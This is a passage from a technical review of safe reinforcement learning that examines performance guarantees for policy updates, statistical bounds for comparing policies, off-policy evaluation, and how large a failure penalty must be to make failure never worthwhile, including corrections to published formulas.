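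Smaller updates would make the guarantee useful. With ε_C still at 0.1, limiting the excess cost to 10 would require δ of about 0.000003, some 3,000 times smaller than the value used. The actual requirement is less strict because ε_C also shrinks as the two policies become more alike. The paper acknowledges that following the theory exactly would require very small steps when γ is close to 1. It calls its bound "tight" in the sense that both sides are zero when the two policies are identical, which is a weaker property than the one Lobel and Parr prove.

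CPO stayed within its cost limit much better in practice than its guarantee requires. In the two tasks with a simple point-shaped robot, its cost followed the threshold almost exactly, while a method that adjusts the weight of a cost penalty as it learns often overshot or overcorrected during training. These results support the algorithm, but the bound can't explain them because it allows much larger violations. The implementation also approximates the exact update and estimates its terms from samples, and the guarantee covers neither the approximation error nor the sampling error.

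### Limiting the probability of a high cost

An expected cost below the threshold still allows occasional disasters. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, extend CPO to limit the probability that a trajectory's total cost exceeds a limit ℓ. They use Cantelli's inequality, which applies to any quantity with mean μ and finite variance σ²:

P(total cost ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (ℓ − μ)²), for μ below ℓ

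Keeping this probability at or below 2% requires 49σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)², so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. With a limit of 150 and a standard deviation of 10, the expected cost can be at most 80. If costs were normally distributed, about two standard deviations would be enough.

The experiments tested the method on a walking robot with a limited battery, a robot that must reach a goal while avoiding hazards, and a small grid of ice. They compared it with a version of CPO that assigns a cost of 1 to exceeding the limit. All runs aimed for a violation probability of at most 2%, and the table gives averages over the second half of training in 30 runs.

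| Task | Violations, Cantelli | Violations, CPO | Reward, Cantelli | Reward, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery robot | 0.2% | 3.0% | 81 | 203 |
| Hazards | 1.1% | 6.0% | 4.0 | 12.1 |
| Ice grid | 1.6% | 4.1% | 0.67 | 0.96 |

The Cantelli method met the target on average in every task, and in 87% to 100% of individual runs, but it greatly reduced reward. Some of this caution was justified. In the battery task, the limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost. Under a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding it would be around one in a billion, but the real rate was about two million times higher.

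The method's worst-case guarantee for each update assumes bounded costs and has the same factor of (1 − γ)⁻² as CPO's, where γ is now the discount factor for costs. The experiments used undiscounted costs (γ = 1), which make this factor infinite, so the guarantee does not explain their success either.

### Comparing policies by running them

If running both policies is safe, an engineer can average their returns and avoid the need for a simulator. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of such an average. For n independent returns that all lie in an interval of length b, the average is within

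b × √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. (Here δ is the chance of being wrong, not the size of an update.) To estimate a value to within 1 at 95% confidence, when b = 100, takes n = 100² × ln(40)/2, or about 18,400 trajectories. If each one lasts 688 steps, long enough to leave out at most 0.1 of the return, a robot acting fifty times a second needs about 70 hours.

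The inequality needs a known range for the return because a sample can easily miss a rare event, such as the one-in-a-thousand fall in the first section. Suppose every run without a fall returns 100. If a fall returns 0, the policy's value is 99.9, but if a fall returns −1,000,000, the value is about −900. A sample without a fall looks the same in both cases, so only a known lower limit on the return can rule out the value of −900.

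Comparing two policies requires a confidence interval for each. In *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020) replace the policy in use only when the lower limit for the new policy is at least the upper limit for the old one. If each limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the comparison has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. At that level, 106 runs of each gait are enough if the observed gap is 26.4, which is the true difference between the two. An observed gap of 1 requires about 73,800 runs of each, because halving the uncertainty takes four times as much data.

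Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range, so it prepares for the worst case, in which half the returns are at each end. Returns from a reliable policy are usually close together. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove a bound that uses the sample variance V as well. In the original units, the true value is at least the average return minus

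√(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7b ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term depends on how much the returns vary. The second depends on the range, but shrinks in proportion to n instead of its square root.

If the standard deviation is 5, the new bound takes 1,363 runs to give a lower limit within 1 of the average at 95% confidence, compared with 14,979 for the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality. For the policy on the ramp, which falls one time in five and has a standard deviation of 40, the new bound takes about 13,500 runs, only a tenth fewer than Hoeffding's. At the largest possible standard deviation, 50, it takes just over 20,000, more than Hoeffding's. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise recommends variance-based bounds when a policy is reliable and its returns are concentrated.

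The range term also allows for falls that don't appear in the sample. If 500 runs all return 100, the sample variance is zero, but the empirical Bernstein bound still subtracts 1.7 from the mean and gives a lower limit of 98.3. If the policy falls in one run in a thousand, its true value is 99.9, so the limit holds.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply a similar test to language models. They train a model on one part of the data, then use prompts from the other part to calculate an upper limit on the expected harmfulness of its responses. A second network, trained on human comparisons, scores the harm. If the limit is too high, the procedure returns no model. The main method uses Student's t-test, which doesn't require a known range for the harm scores, and an appendix gives a version with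 Hoeffding's inequality. The t-test is exact only when the average score is normally distributed. This is a reasonable approximation for large samples, but the t-test gives no protection against a severe harm too rare to have appeared in the test data.

### Judging a policy from another policy's data

Running a new policy may be the very thing that is unsafe. Off-policy evaluation estimates its value from trajectories that another policy, the behaviour policy, has already produced. The standard method is importance sampling. It multiplies each trajectory's return by a weight, which is the product over all steps of

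(probability of the chosen action under the new policy)/(its probability under the behaviour policy)

Returns get more weight when the new policy is more likely than the old one to take the actions that produced them, and on average the weighted returns equal the new policy's value. But the weights can be very large, and Hoeffding's inequality has to be applied with the range of the weighted returns, not the original ones.

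For one-step decisions, Jagerman and colleagues calculate the range as the largest reward divided by the smallest probability with which the behaviour policy chose any action. With rewards up to 1 and a smallest probability of 0.01, the range is 100.

The ratios multiply over many steps. Suppose that on each of 50 steps the behaviour policy picks one of two actions with equal probability, and the new policy picks the first with probability 0.55. The policies are almost the same, and the ratio on each step is either 1.1 or 0.9. Returns over 50 steps lie between 0 and 39.5, but the largest weight is 1.1 to the power 50, or about 117, so the range of weighted returns is about 4,640. For a lower limit within 1 of the average at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2,340 trajectories if they come from the new policy, and about 32 million if they come from the behaviour policy.

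Almost all of this increase comes from weights that hardly ever occur. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, use the variance of the weights instead of their maximum. By a version of Cantelli's inequality, the true value is at least the weighted average minus

M × √((1 − δ)w/(δn))

with probability at least 1 − δ, where M is the largest absolute return and w is the average squared weight. In the example, the average squared ratio on each step is 1.01, so w is 1.01 to the power 50, or 1.64. The bound needs about 49,000 trajectories, some 660 times fewer than Hoeffding's inequality. It still uses a limit on the unweighted return, M.

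When the action is a continuous quantity, such as the force from a motor, the weights may have no upper limit. For example, if both policies draw the force from a normal distribution and the new one has the larger variance, the weight grows without limit as the force becomes more extreme. Hoeffding's inequality then can't be used, even though every return is bounded. The variance-based bound still works as long as the new policy's variance is less than twice the old one's.

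Neither bound works well when the policies differ a lot over many steps. If the behaviour policy picks the first action with probability 0.1 and the new policy picks it with probability 0.5, the average squared ratio is 2.78 on each step and more than 10²² over 50 steps. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the variance by predicting the return with a learned model and using the data only to correct the prediction. The weights apply to the model's errors, which are small if the model is good, and the estimate is right on average even if the model is bad.

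Clipping the weighted returns also reduces their range. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes choosing a threshold without looking at the data and replacing every larger value with it. If no return is negative, clipping can only lower the average, so a lower limit calculated from the clipped values is still valid. If returns can be negative, the engineer must first shift them above zero using a known lower bound, which is impossible if the penalty for failure has an unknown size. Even with clipping, the estimate can fail. When *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) tested a bound of this kind on 50-step trajectories, the estimator failed because the two policies had too little in common.

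One can also divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. For one-step decisions with rewards between 0 and 1, this keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 whatever the weights are, but makes it slightly wrong on average. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) derives a lower limit that corrects for this bias, and found that using it to select policies gave better policies than using the competing bounds.

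Many practitioners give up the strict guarantee. Jiang and Li call strict intervals "usually too pessimistic" and use normal approximations in their own experiments. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) reports that bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, needs about a tenth as much data as the strict inequalities. The bootstrap's stated confidence level is only approximate, however, and resampling cannot produce a failure that is not in the data.

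A guarantee also fails if the same data are used to train and test the new policy, because training favours policies that happened to do well on those data. Jiang and Li require separate data for the test, and Chittepu and colleagues set some data aside for it. Jagerman and colleagues' algorithm trains and tests on the same records and repeats the test every round, but its proof covers only a single test with valid limits. The chance of ever choosing a worse policy could therefore be higher than the figure in their theorem.

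### When do the bounds decide a comparison?

We can use a bound to tell which of two policies is better when its uncertainty is smaller than the observed gap between them. The bound is vacuous when its uncertainty is as large as the width of the return interval. The table gives the thresholds for both cases when returns lie between 0 and 100. For the simulator and the test runs, the uncertainty is the total for both policies. For the update, it is the largest loss of value that CPO's guarantee allows at δ = 0.01.

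| Method | Uncertainty below 10 | Uncertainty of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator (Lobel and Parr) | Error ε below 0.053% | Error ε above 1.01% |
| Policy update (CPO) | Largest average advantage below 0.007 | Largest average advantage above 0.071 |
| Running both policies (Hoeffding) | At least 738 runs of each | 7 runs of each or fewer |

Direct runs are the only method here that an engineer can always improve by collecting more data. The other two need an accurate simulator or a very small update, and both requirements become much stricter as γ approaches 1.

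An inconclusive comparison does not show that the policies are equally good. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a narrow interval above the current policy's value suggests that deployment is safe, while a wide one suggests that the data cannot support a confident claim. When the interval is wide, the cautious choice is to keep the current policy if it is known to be safe.

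Lowering γ tightens every bound, but it also gives later rewards less weight. At γ = 0.9, a 1% simulator error changes the value by at most 0.83 out of 10, compared with 49.7 out of 100 at γ = 0.99. But a fall 100 steps away has a weight of about 0.00003 at γ = 0.9, instead of 0.37, so the comparison between policies would be more certain but would almost ignore the fall.

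## How large must a penalty be to make failure never worthwhile?

A failure penalty is large enough if the agent's best possible return with a failure is lower than its worst possible return without one. Bounded, discounted rewards make both returns finite, so a designer can calculate the penalty in advance. The calculations below assume a deterministic world, where each action has a single certain result, and an agent that finds the best policy. The next section drops both assumptions. Examples use γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

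### When ending an episode is the best outcome

Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that whether an agent avoids or seeks a terminal state can depend on where zero lies in the reward interval. Their idealised agent knows exactly how its world works. If rewards are never negative and at least one action has positive value, the agent avoids any action that is certain to end the episode at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can, because ending the episode yields zero, which is more than it could get by continuing.

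Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that an agent given only negative rewards would shut itself down once it became capable enough, which might stop it from becoming dangerously capable. They concede that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a safe way to shut down would be hard.

The effect also makes learning algorithms difficult to judge. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, isolates it in a world with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a bias towards ending episodes early does well in the second version and badly in the first, so a good score on only one version is weak evidence that the algorithm works.

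*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found the same bias in agents that learn their reward from an expert's demonstrations. With only positive rewards, agents failed every task and ran each episode to the time limit, since finishing would have stopped the rewards. With only negative rewards, they did well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. When episodes could also end in other ways, these agents ended them sooner but succeeded less often than agents with "neutral" rewards, which were designed to favour neither early nor late endings.

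Many reward intervals contain both positive and negative numbers. For example, rewards in the walking task with a penalty for large actions range from −2 to 1. If a robot's best gait earns −0.2 per step, walking forever has a value of −20 and falling at once has a value of about 0, so the robot does better by falling.

### The alive bonus

A common remedy is an alive bonus, a fixed reward for every step on which the robot has not fallen. In Gymnasium's *Hopper*, a standard test task, a simulated one-legged robot receives a reward on each step equal to its forward speed, minus a small penalty for motor effort, plus an alive bonus of 1. The episode ends after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the robot's torso drops to 0.7 metres or tilts by about 11 degrees.

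Without the bonus, a hopper that stands still earns nothing for speed and loses up to 0.003 per step for the effort of balancing, so it would do slightly better by falling. The bonus raises its reward to at least 0.997 per step, which gives a discounted return of at least 99.7 over unlimited time.

An alive bonus of b is equivalent to a penalty of b on every step after a fall. Subtracting b from every reward, including the zeros after a fall, lowers every return by b/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same. The robot then gets its original reward while upright and −b on every step after a fall. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 therefore deters falls as much as a lump-sum penalty of 100.

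Robot-training software such as mjlab offers both a survival bonus and a termination penalty as standard reward terms. *HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a constant survival reward to train walking controllers for humanoid robots, including Boston Dynamics' Atlas. This term is meant to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows what can happen without such a term. It plots a simulated pendulum's score against its controller's settings. When episodes could end early and rewards were negative, new false optima appeared where the controller scored well by ending the episode. The paper argues that earlier work had underemphasised this danger.

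An entropy bonus can also act as an alive bonus. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) notes that if the agent stops receiving the entropy bonus after a failure, losing it is a further penalty.

The size of the bonus matters in practice. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then tested it without any bonus. The bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. Without a bonus, the algorithm struggled to find a basic walking gait, and with a bonus of 5 it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of the reward. An exact optimiser would not neglect the rest, because the bonus adds the same amount to the return of every policy that never falls.

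### A penalty for delayed failures

Even when no reward is negative, an agent may get a higher return from a policy that eventually fails. Suppose a robot can stand still forever for a reward of 0, or sprint along a ledge for a reward of 1 per step and fall off after 11 steps. Sprinting has a discounted return of about 10.5 and standing still has a return of 0, so the best policy is to sprint and fall.

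*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calculates a penalty that rules out such choices. In one example, a car is approaching a pedestrian too fast to stop in time. Its state is irrecoverable, meaning that it is not yet a safety violation but every course of action leads to one. The designer only has to mark the violations, since finding the irrecoverable states would require knowledge of the dynamics.

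The calculation assumes that once the agent enters any irrecoverable state, a violation follows within a fixed number of steps, H\*, whatever the agent does. For the car, H\* is at most the number of steps it needs to stop. After a violation, the agent stays in the failure state and receives −C on every step.

An action is unsafe if it leads to a violation or an irrecoverable state, and safe otherwise. The lemma states that if

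C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H\* − r_max

then every safe action has a higher optimal Q-value than every unsafe action in the same state. An optimal policy therefore never takes an unsafe action when a safe one is available.

To prove this, start with the best return that can follow an unsafe action. The agent receives r_max on every step until the violation, which comes as late as possible. (A later violation is better for the agent because −C is below r_max, as the condition on C ensures.) If the violation comes after n steps, the return is

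r_max(1 + γ + … + γ^(n−1)) − C(γ^n + γ^(n+1) + …) = [r_max(1 − γ^n) − Cγ^n]/(1 − γ)

A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can avoid violations forever, earning at least r_min on every step. The best policy from that state does at least as well, so the Q-value of the safe action is at least r_min/(1 − γ).

Failure is never worthwhile if the first return is below the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives

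r_max(1 − γ^n) − Cγ^n < r_min

and solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^n − r_max

Thomas and colleagues set n = H\*, but the correct value is n = H\* + 1. H\* counts steps from the irrecoverable state, and the agent also receives a reward for the action that takes it there.

The sprinting robot's first step takes it into an irrecoverable state, and it falls ten steps later, so H\* = 10. The published condition requires C > 0.106, but with C = 0.11, sprinting still has a return of about 0.62, which is better than standing still. The corrected condition requires C > 0.117, which makes sprinting worse than standing still.

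The table gives the smallest per-step penalties for rewards between 0 and 1. A per-step penalty of C that continues forever is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ) at the moment of failure, which is 100 times larger when γ = 0.99.

| H\* | Per step, published | Per step, corrected | Lump sum, published | Lump sum, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.106 | 0.117 | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 1.76 | 173 | 176 |
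| 500 | 151 | 153 | 15,120 | 15,273 |

At fifty actions a second, these values of H\* correspond to 0.2, 2 and 10 seconds. A car that can stop within four seconds has an H\* of at most 200, which requires a penalty of about 6.5 per step. The correction multiplies the first term of the formula by 1/γ, which raises that term by about 1% at γ = 0.99 but would double it at γ = 0.5.

The first term depends on the length of the reward interval and the second on its position. Moving the rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] raises the required C by 1, or the lump sum by 100. An alive bonus of b lowers the required C by b. With a bonus of 1, the robot needs no further penalty if H\* is at most 67, but at H\* = 500 it still needs a penalty of about 152 per step.

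A large penalty also makes policies harder to compare. With C = 153, the reward interval is 154 times as long as before. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the new return interval, then requires almost 24,000 times as many test runs to guarantee the same accuracy.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) derives a penalty from a similar comparison, between the highest return of an unsafe trajectory and the lowest return of a safe trajectory of the same length. The penalty is proportional to the predicted risk of each action, so the agent is penalized before it reaches a violation.

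### Using a learned model

The lemma concerns the true optimal Q-values, which the agent can't compute without knowing the dynamics. Thomas and colleagues extend it to a learned model that predicts a set of possible next states. They call the model calibrated if this set always contains the true next state. The agent then uses a pessimistic version of the Bellman operator:

(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × [min over predicted states s′ of max over actions a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

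This operator is a contraction for the same reason as the ordinary one, so repeated updates converge to a single pessimistic Q. This Q is never higher than the true optimal Q, because the true next state is among the predicted ones.

Suppose the agent is in a safe state and some action has a pessimistic Q-value of at least r_min/(1 − γ). If C is large enough, every unsafe action has a true Q-value below this threshold, and so its pessimistic Q-value is also below it. The action with the highest pessimistic Q-value must therefore be safe. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the threshold is 0.

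Such an action may not exist in states unlike the agent's data. In those states, a calibrated model must predict a large set of next states to ensure that it includes the true one. That set may include violations, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

### The robot experiments

The practical algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), trains several neural networks to predict the next state and reward. After each episode, it retrains them on all the data collected so far and re-estimates C from the smallest and largest rewards observed. It then simulates short trajectories from states the robot has visited and uses these trajectories to improve the policy.

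The theory uses the worst of the networks' predictions, but SMBPO averages over them because Thomas and colleagues found that using the worst one was too conservative and hindered exploration. H\* is also unknown, and the algorithm's only horizon is the length of its simulated trajectories, which was ten steps in all the experiments. If the formula for C used a simulation length of at least H\* + 1, it would also cover the missing step in the lemma.

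The experiments used four simulated robots: a hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged ant and a humanoid. The robots were rewarded for moving forward, with a small deduction for large actions. A violation ended the episode. For the cheetah, a violation meant touching the ground with its head, and for the others it meant falling over. Thomas and colleagues removed the usual bonuses for staying alive so that the reward would not already discourage falls. They ran each algorithm five times.

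SMBPO achieved similar or higher returns than four model-free safe-learning methods, with a fraction of their violations. Two of those methods adjust the weight of a safety constraint during training, one subtracts a learned estimate of risk from the reward, and one switches to a separate recovery policy when it predicts danger. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because SMBPO could also learn from simulated falls.

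The comparison with MBPO, which SMBPO builds on, is more informative because MBPO corresponds to SMBPO with C = 0. MBPO needed about as much data as SMBPO to learn the tasks but had more violations. Another baseline was MBPO with the alive bonus restored, which by the equivalence above amounts to setting C equal to the bonus.

Thomas and colleagues also fixed C by hand at several values. Higher values led to substantially fewer violations, but the robots learned to move forward more slowly. This trade-off does not follow from the lemma, because once C is above the threshold, raising it further has no effect on the best policy.

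### Why a finite penalty is enough

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) examines when penalising failure leads to the same policies as forbidding it. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. The agent incurs a one-time penalty p when it reaches a failure state.

A policy that stays in the viability kernel never incurs the penalty p, so its return does not depend on p. A policy that leaves the kernel fails within some number of steps T (the same quantity as H\*), so the penalty reduces its return, measured from the moment it leaves, by at least γ^T p. Because rewards are bounded, it can gain only a finite amount by leaving. A large enough penalty therefore makes leaving worse than staying.

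Raising the penalty further only lowers the returns of policies that fail. The ranking of the safe policies stays the same, so the best policy is also the best one under an outright ban on failure. If the agent starts in an irrecoverable state, a larger penalty lowers the value of that state but cannot prevent failure.

In discrete time, the theorem guarantees safety for any penalty above

p\* = [R(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V_min]/γ^T

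The terms are as follows.

- R is the highest reward available outside the viability kernel.
- r_out is the highest reward for an action that leads outside the kernel, and r_in is the lowest reward for an action that leads into it.
- V_min is the lowest value, over all states in the kernel, of the best safe policy.

With rewards between 0 and 1, T = 10 and V_min = 0, this threshold is 12.7, compared with 11.7 for the corrected lemma. It is higher by 1 because Massiani and colleagues allow the agent to collect a reward of 1 in the failure state. Their formula also includes the reward for the action that leaves the kernel, which the published lemma omits.

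The new formula gives a lower threshold if the designer knows more about the task. Suppose the robot can earn at least 0.6 per step from every state in which it can still avoid falling, so V_min is at least 60. At T = 100, the required penalty drops from 177 to 13. At T = 10, the formula gives a negative number, so falling is never worthwhile, even without a penalty.

Designers rarely know these quantities exactly. In *ROSARL* (2023), the agent instead estimates the necessary penalty while it learns the task, based on how well it can control its surroundings and how long it takes to get from one state to another.

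The size of the penalty needed depends heavily on the choice of reward. Massiani and colleagues simulate a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with a discount factor of γ = 0.6. If the satellite receives a reward of 1 for holding its target position and 0 otherwise, any positive penalty is enough. If it receives 1 for being near the right distance from the planet, whatever its speed, the threshold rises to 111, because a satellite that can no longer avoid failure can still collect rewards before it fails. If it instead loses reward for high speed and thruster use, the threshold rises to 136, because staying safe can then mean losing a lot of reward.

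### Time to failure

Both formulas divide by a power of γ, so the required penalty grows exponentially with the time to failure. At γ = 0.99, every 69 extra steps roughly double the first term of the lemma's formula. Short-sighted agents, which have a lower γ, need much larger penalties. With H\* = 100 and rewards between 0 and 1, the corrected lemma requires a penalty of 0.106 per step at γ = 0.999, 1.76 at γ = 0.99, and about 42,000 at γ = 0.9.

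Looking further ahead does not always reduce the penalty needed. Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot that loses 1 per unit of time while on a shelf and gains 1 per unit of time while falling. It stops losing reward if it reaches the far end, and receives the penalty if it hits the ground. Crossing the shelf takes five units of time and falling takes one. With a discounting horizon of 0.5, the smallest safe penalty is 6.9. At a horizon of 1.5 it is 4.2, but at 10 it rises to 5.4 because the robot gives more weight to the losses from crossing.

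The theorem also assumes a limit, H\*, on the time to failure from an irrecoverable state. This limit always exists in a world with finitely many states. An agent that returned to the same irrecoverable state could repeat the loop forever and never fail, which contradicts the definition of irrecoverable, so H\* cannot exceed the number of irrecoverable states. That number may be far too large to give a useful penalty.

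In a continuous state space, there may be no limit to how long an unavoidable failure can be delayed. For example, a pendulum may lean slightly too far for its motor to bring it back. The closer it is to the point where the motor exactly balances gravity, the longer the motor can delay the fall. Massiani and colleagues argue that real systems often fail within a limited time even when a smooth mathematical model predicts otherwise.

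Another approach looks only a fixed number of steps ahead and blocks unsafe actions directly. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces each action with the closest one that keeps the agent in states from which it can very probably avoid failure over those steps. This method doesn't need a penalty, but it can miss failures beyond its horizon.

If a designer has to use a penalty, Massiani and colleagues recommend applying it at the first irrecoverable state rather than a later one. For example, if a robot is certain to fall once it leans past some angle, treating that angle as the failure could reduce H\* from 100 to 10 and the lump sum from 176 to 11.7. But if the designer sets the angle too low, the robot will also avoid positions from which it could have recovered.

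### Reusing the lemma on recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy only on recorded data. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies the 2022 lemma to this setting, with the same exponent H\*. Its method generates examples of unsafe actions and of actions unlike those in the data, then lowers their estimated Q-values below −C.

In the proof, −C is the reward on each step after a violation, but the algorithm uses it as an upper limit on the whole Q-value. The limit is low enough when rewards are between 0 and 1, because no safe action has a value below 0. When rewards are between −1 and 0 and H\* = 10, the limit is about −1.1, while a safe action can have a value as low as −100, so the agent could rank an unsafe action above a safe one. A limit below r_min/(1 − γ) would prevent this if it applied to every unsafe action, but the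 method only limits their average.

On nine simulated control tasks, the method averaged a cost of 0.08, where anything below 1 counts as safe, and a reward of 0.72. The next safest method had a cost of 0.25 and a reward of 0.48. Because the first method also overestimates the costs of unsafe actions, these results do not show how much its limit on Q-values contributes.

Tao and colleagues also varied how many steps before a violation their method starts treating actions as unsafe. In a task where a car drives in a circle, extending this window from 1 step to 14 reduced the cost from 2.40 to 0.02 and the reward from 1.03 to 0.67. At 32 steps, the cost was zero and the reward was 0.53.

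In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) mark failures early for a different reason. Their data contain few violations or none, so they simulate some with a learned model. The model's errors build up with each simulated step, so distant failures are hard to predict. They therefore ask a language model to write a cost function that also marks states close to a violation as unsafe, which puts irrecoverable states fewer steps from a marked failure. To keep the cost function from being too cautious, they check that the share of safe recorded states it marks as unsafe stays within a chosen range.

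## Do penalties still work when outcomes are uncertain or learning is imperfect?

A penalty can still make failure not worth it when outcomes are random, but how large it must be depends on how likely failure is as well as how soon it comes. An agent that takes a small risk rarely incurs the penalty, so the penalty must be very large to deter small risks. Examples again use γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

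### How likely is failure?

If the agent receives a one-time penalty F for failing after T steps, its return falls by γ^T F. A policy's discounted failure probability is the average of γ^T over all its trajectories, counting those that never fail as 0. With γ = 0.99, a policy that fails immediately with probability 0.1 and otherwise never fails has a discounted failure probability of 0.1. If the same failure comes 100 steps later, this drops to 0.037.

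Assume that at least one policy never fails, and that every policy that can fail has a discounted failure probability of at least η. The return interval then limits both kinds of policy:

value of an unsafe policy ≤ r_max/(1 − γ) − ηF

value of a safe policy ≥ r_min/(1 − γ)

The safe policy is better whenever

F > (r_max − r_min)/((1 − γ)η)

At η = 0.001, a penalty above 100/0.001 = 100,000 is enough.

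If the agent earns nothing after a failure, the required penalty falls by r_max/(1 − γ), to 99,900. In a deterministic world, η is γ to the power H\* + 1, and this version of the formula gives the same lump sums as the corrected lemma in the previous section.

The formula gives a penalty large enough for the worst case, but a particular task may need a much smaller one. Suppose the two-gait robot has a 0.5% chance of breaking on each step when it walks fast. Before any penalty, walking fast is worth 66.9 and walking slowly 60. The discounted failure probability of walking fast is 0.331, so the formula gives a penalty of 202, but any penalty above 20.8 makes the slow gait better.

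In a world with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy is always optimal, and there are only finitely many deterministic policies. The smallest discounted failure probability among the unsafe ones is therefore above zero, so some finite penalty works, though the designer may have no way of finding out how large that penalty must be.

With infinitely many options, there may be no finite penalty that deters every unsafe one. Suppose a robot can stand still for a return of 0, or take a gamble in which it falls at once with probability η and otherwise earns 1 on every step. The gamble is worth 100(1 − η) − ηF, so deterring it takes a penalty F of at least 100/η − 100, which is 99,900 at η = 0.001 and 9,999,900 at η = 0.00001. If the robot can choose gambles with arbitrarily small η, then for any finite penalty, some gamble is still worth taking.

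Continuous actions easily produce this situation. Suppose the robot chooses a setting x between 0 and 1, falls at once with probability x², and otherwise gets a return of 100x. If the penalty for a fall is F, the best setting is about 50/F. Raising the penalty from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the chance of a fall from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 4 million, but no penalty reduces it to zero. That would be good enough for many purposes, but it is weaker than the guarantee that the deterministic theorems give.

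### When every policy carries some risk

Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to extend to noisy systems in which the agent can avoid failure regardless of the noise. Where some risk of failure is unavoidable, as for a robot walking on a slippery floor, they expect penalties to harm performance and recommend an explicit limit on risk.

A version of the formula still holds. If the safest policy has a discounted failure probability of a, and every other policy has one of at least a + Δ, the agent chooses the safest policy when F exceeds (r_max − r_min)/((1 − γ)Δ). This threshold depends on the gap Δ but not on a. If (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ) is 100, a gap of 0.001 requires a penalty above 100,000, even if the safest policy fails a fifth of the time.

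However, "safest" here means having the lowest discounted failure probability, which gives less weight to later failures. Suppose one policy is certain to fail after 500 steps (ten seconds at fifty actions a second), and another has a 5% chance of failing immediately but is safe after that. Their discounted failure probabilities are 0.0066 and 0.05, so a large enough penalty makes the agent choose the policy that is certain to fail.

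The same effect undermines a proposal by Thomas and colleagues, who outline in an appendix how to extend their lemma to random outcomes. For a chosen probability p, they call an action p-irrecoverable if the agent will fail with probability at least p however well it acts afterwards, and p-safe otherwise. They also assume that after a p-irrecoverable action, the chance of a violation within H steps is at least q, whatever the agent does.

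They then compare the lowest possible value of a p-safe action with the highest possible value of a p-irrecoverable one. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty of C on every step after a violation, the p-safe action is better if

C(qγ^H − p) > 1 − qγ^H

The right-hand side is positive, so the condition can hold only if qγ^H is greater than p. But the appendix states that q is necessarily at most p, which makes the left-hand side negative, so no penalty satisfies the condition. The appendix's mistake is to divide by qγ^H − p without reversing the inequality. With p = q = 0.1 and H = 10, its final formula requires only that C be above 1.24. At C = 2, the argument gives a p-safe action a value of at least −20 and a p-irrecoverable one a value of at most 73, which doesn't establish which is better.

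A larger penalty can't help here because of discounting. Suppose a p-safe action fails immediately with probability 0.099, and a p-irrecoverable one fails ten steps later with probability 0.1. Their expected discounted penalties are 9.9C and 9.04C, respectively, so raising C favours the action more likely to fail.

The extension works if there is a clear gap between safe and risky actions. Suppose the agent can keep the probability of ever failing to at most p₁ after a safe action, while a risky action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. If qγ^H is greater than p₁, it is enough that

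C > (1 − qγ^H)/(qγ^H − p₁)

The claim that q can't exceed p is true only if some risky action has a failure probability close to p. If every action's failure probability is well below or well above p, q can be larger. The table gives the equivalent lump sums, C/(1 − γ), when safe actions fail at most 1% of the time.

| Risky actions fail with probability at least | Within 10 steps | Within 100 steps |
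|---|---|---|
| 50% | 124 | 472 |
| 5% | 2,711 | 11,825 |
| 2% | 12,141 | No penalty is enough |

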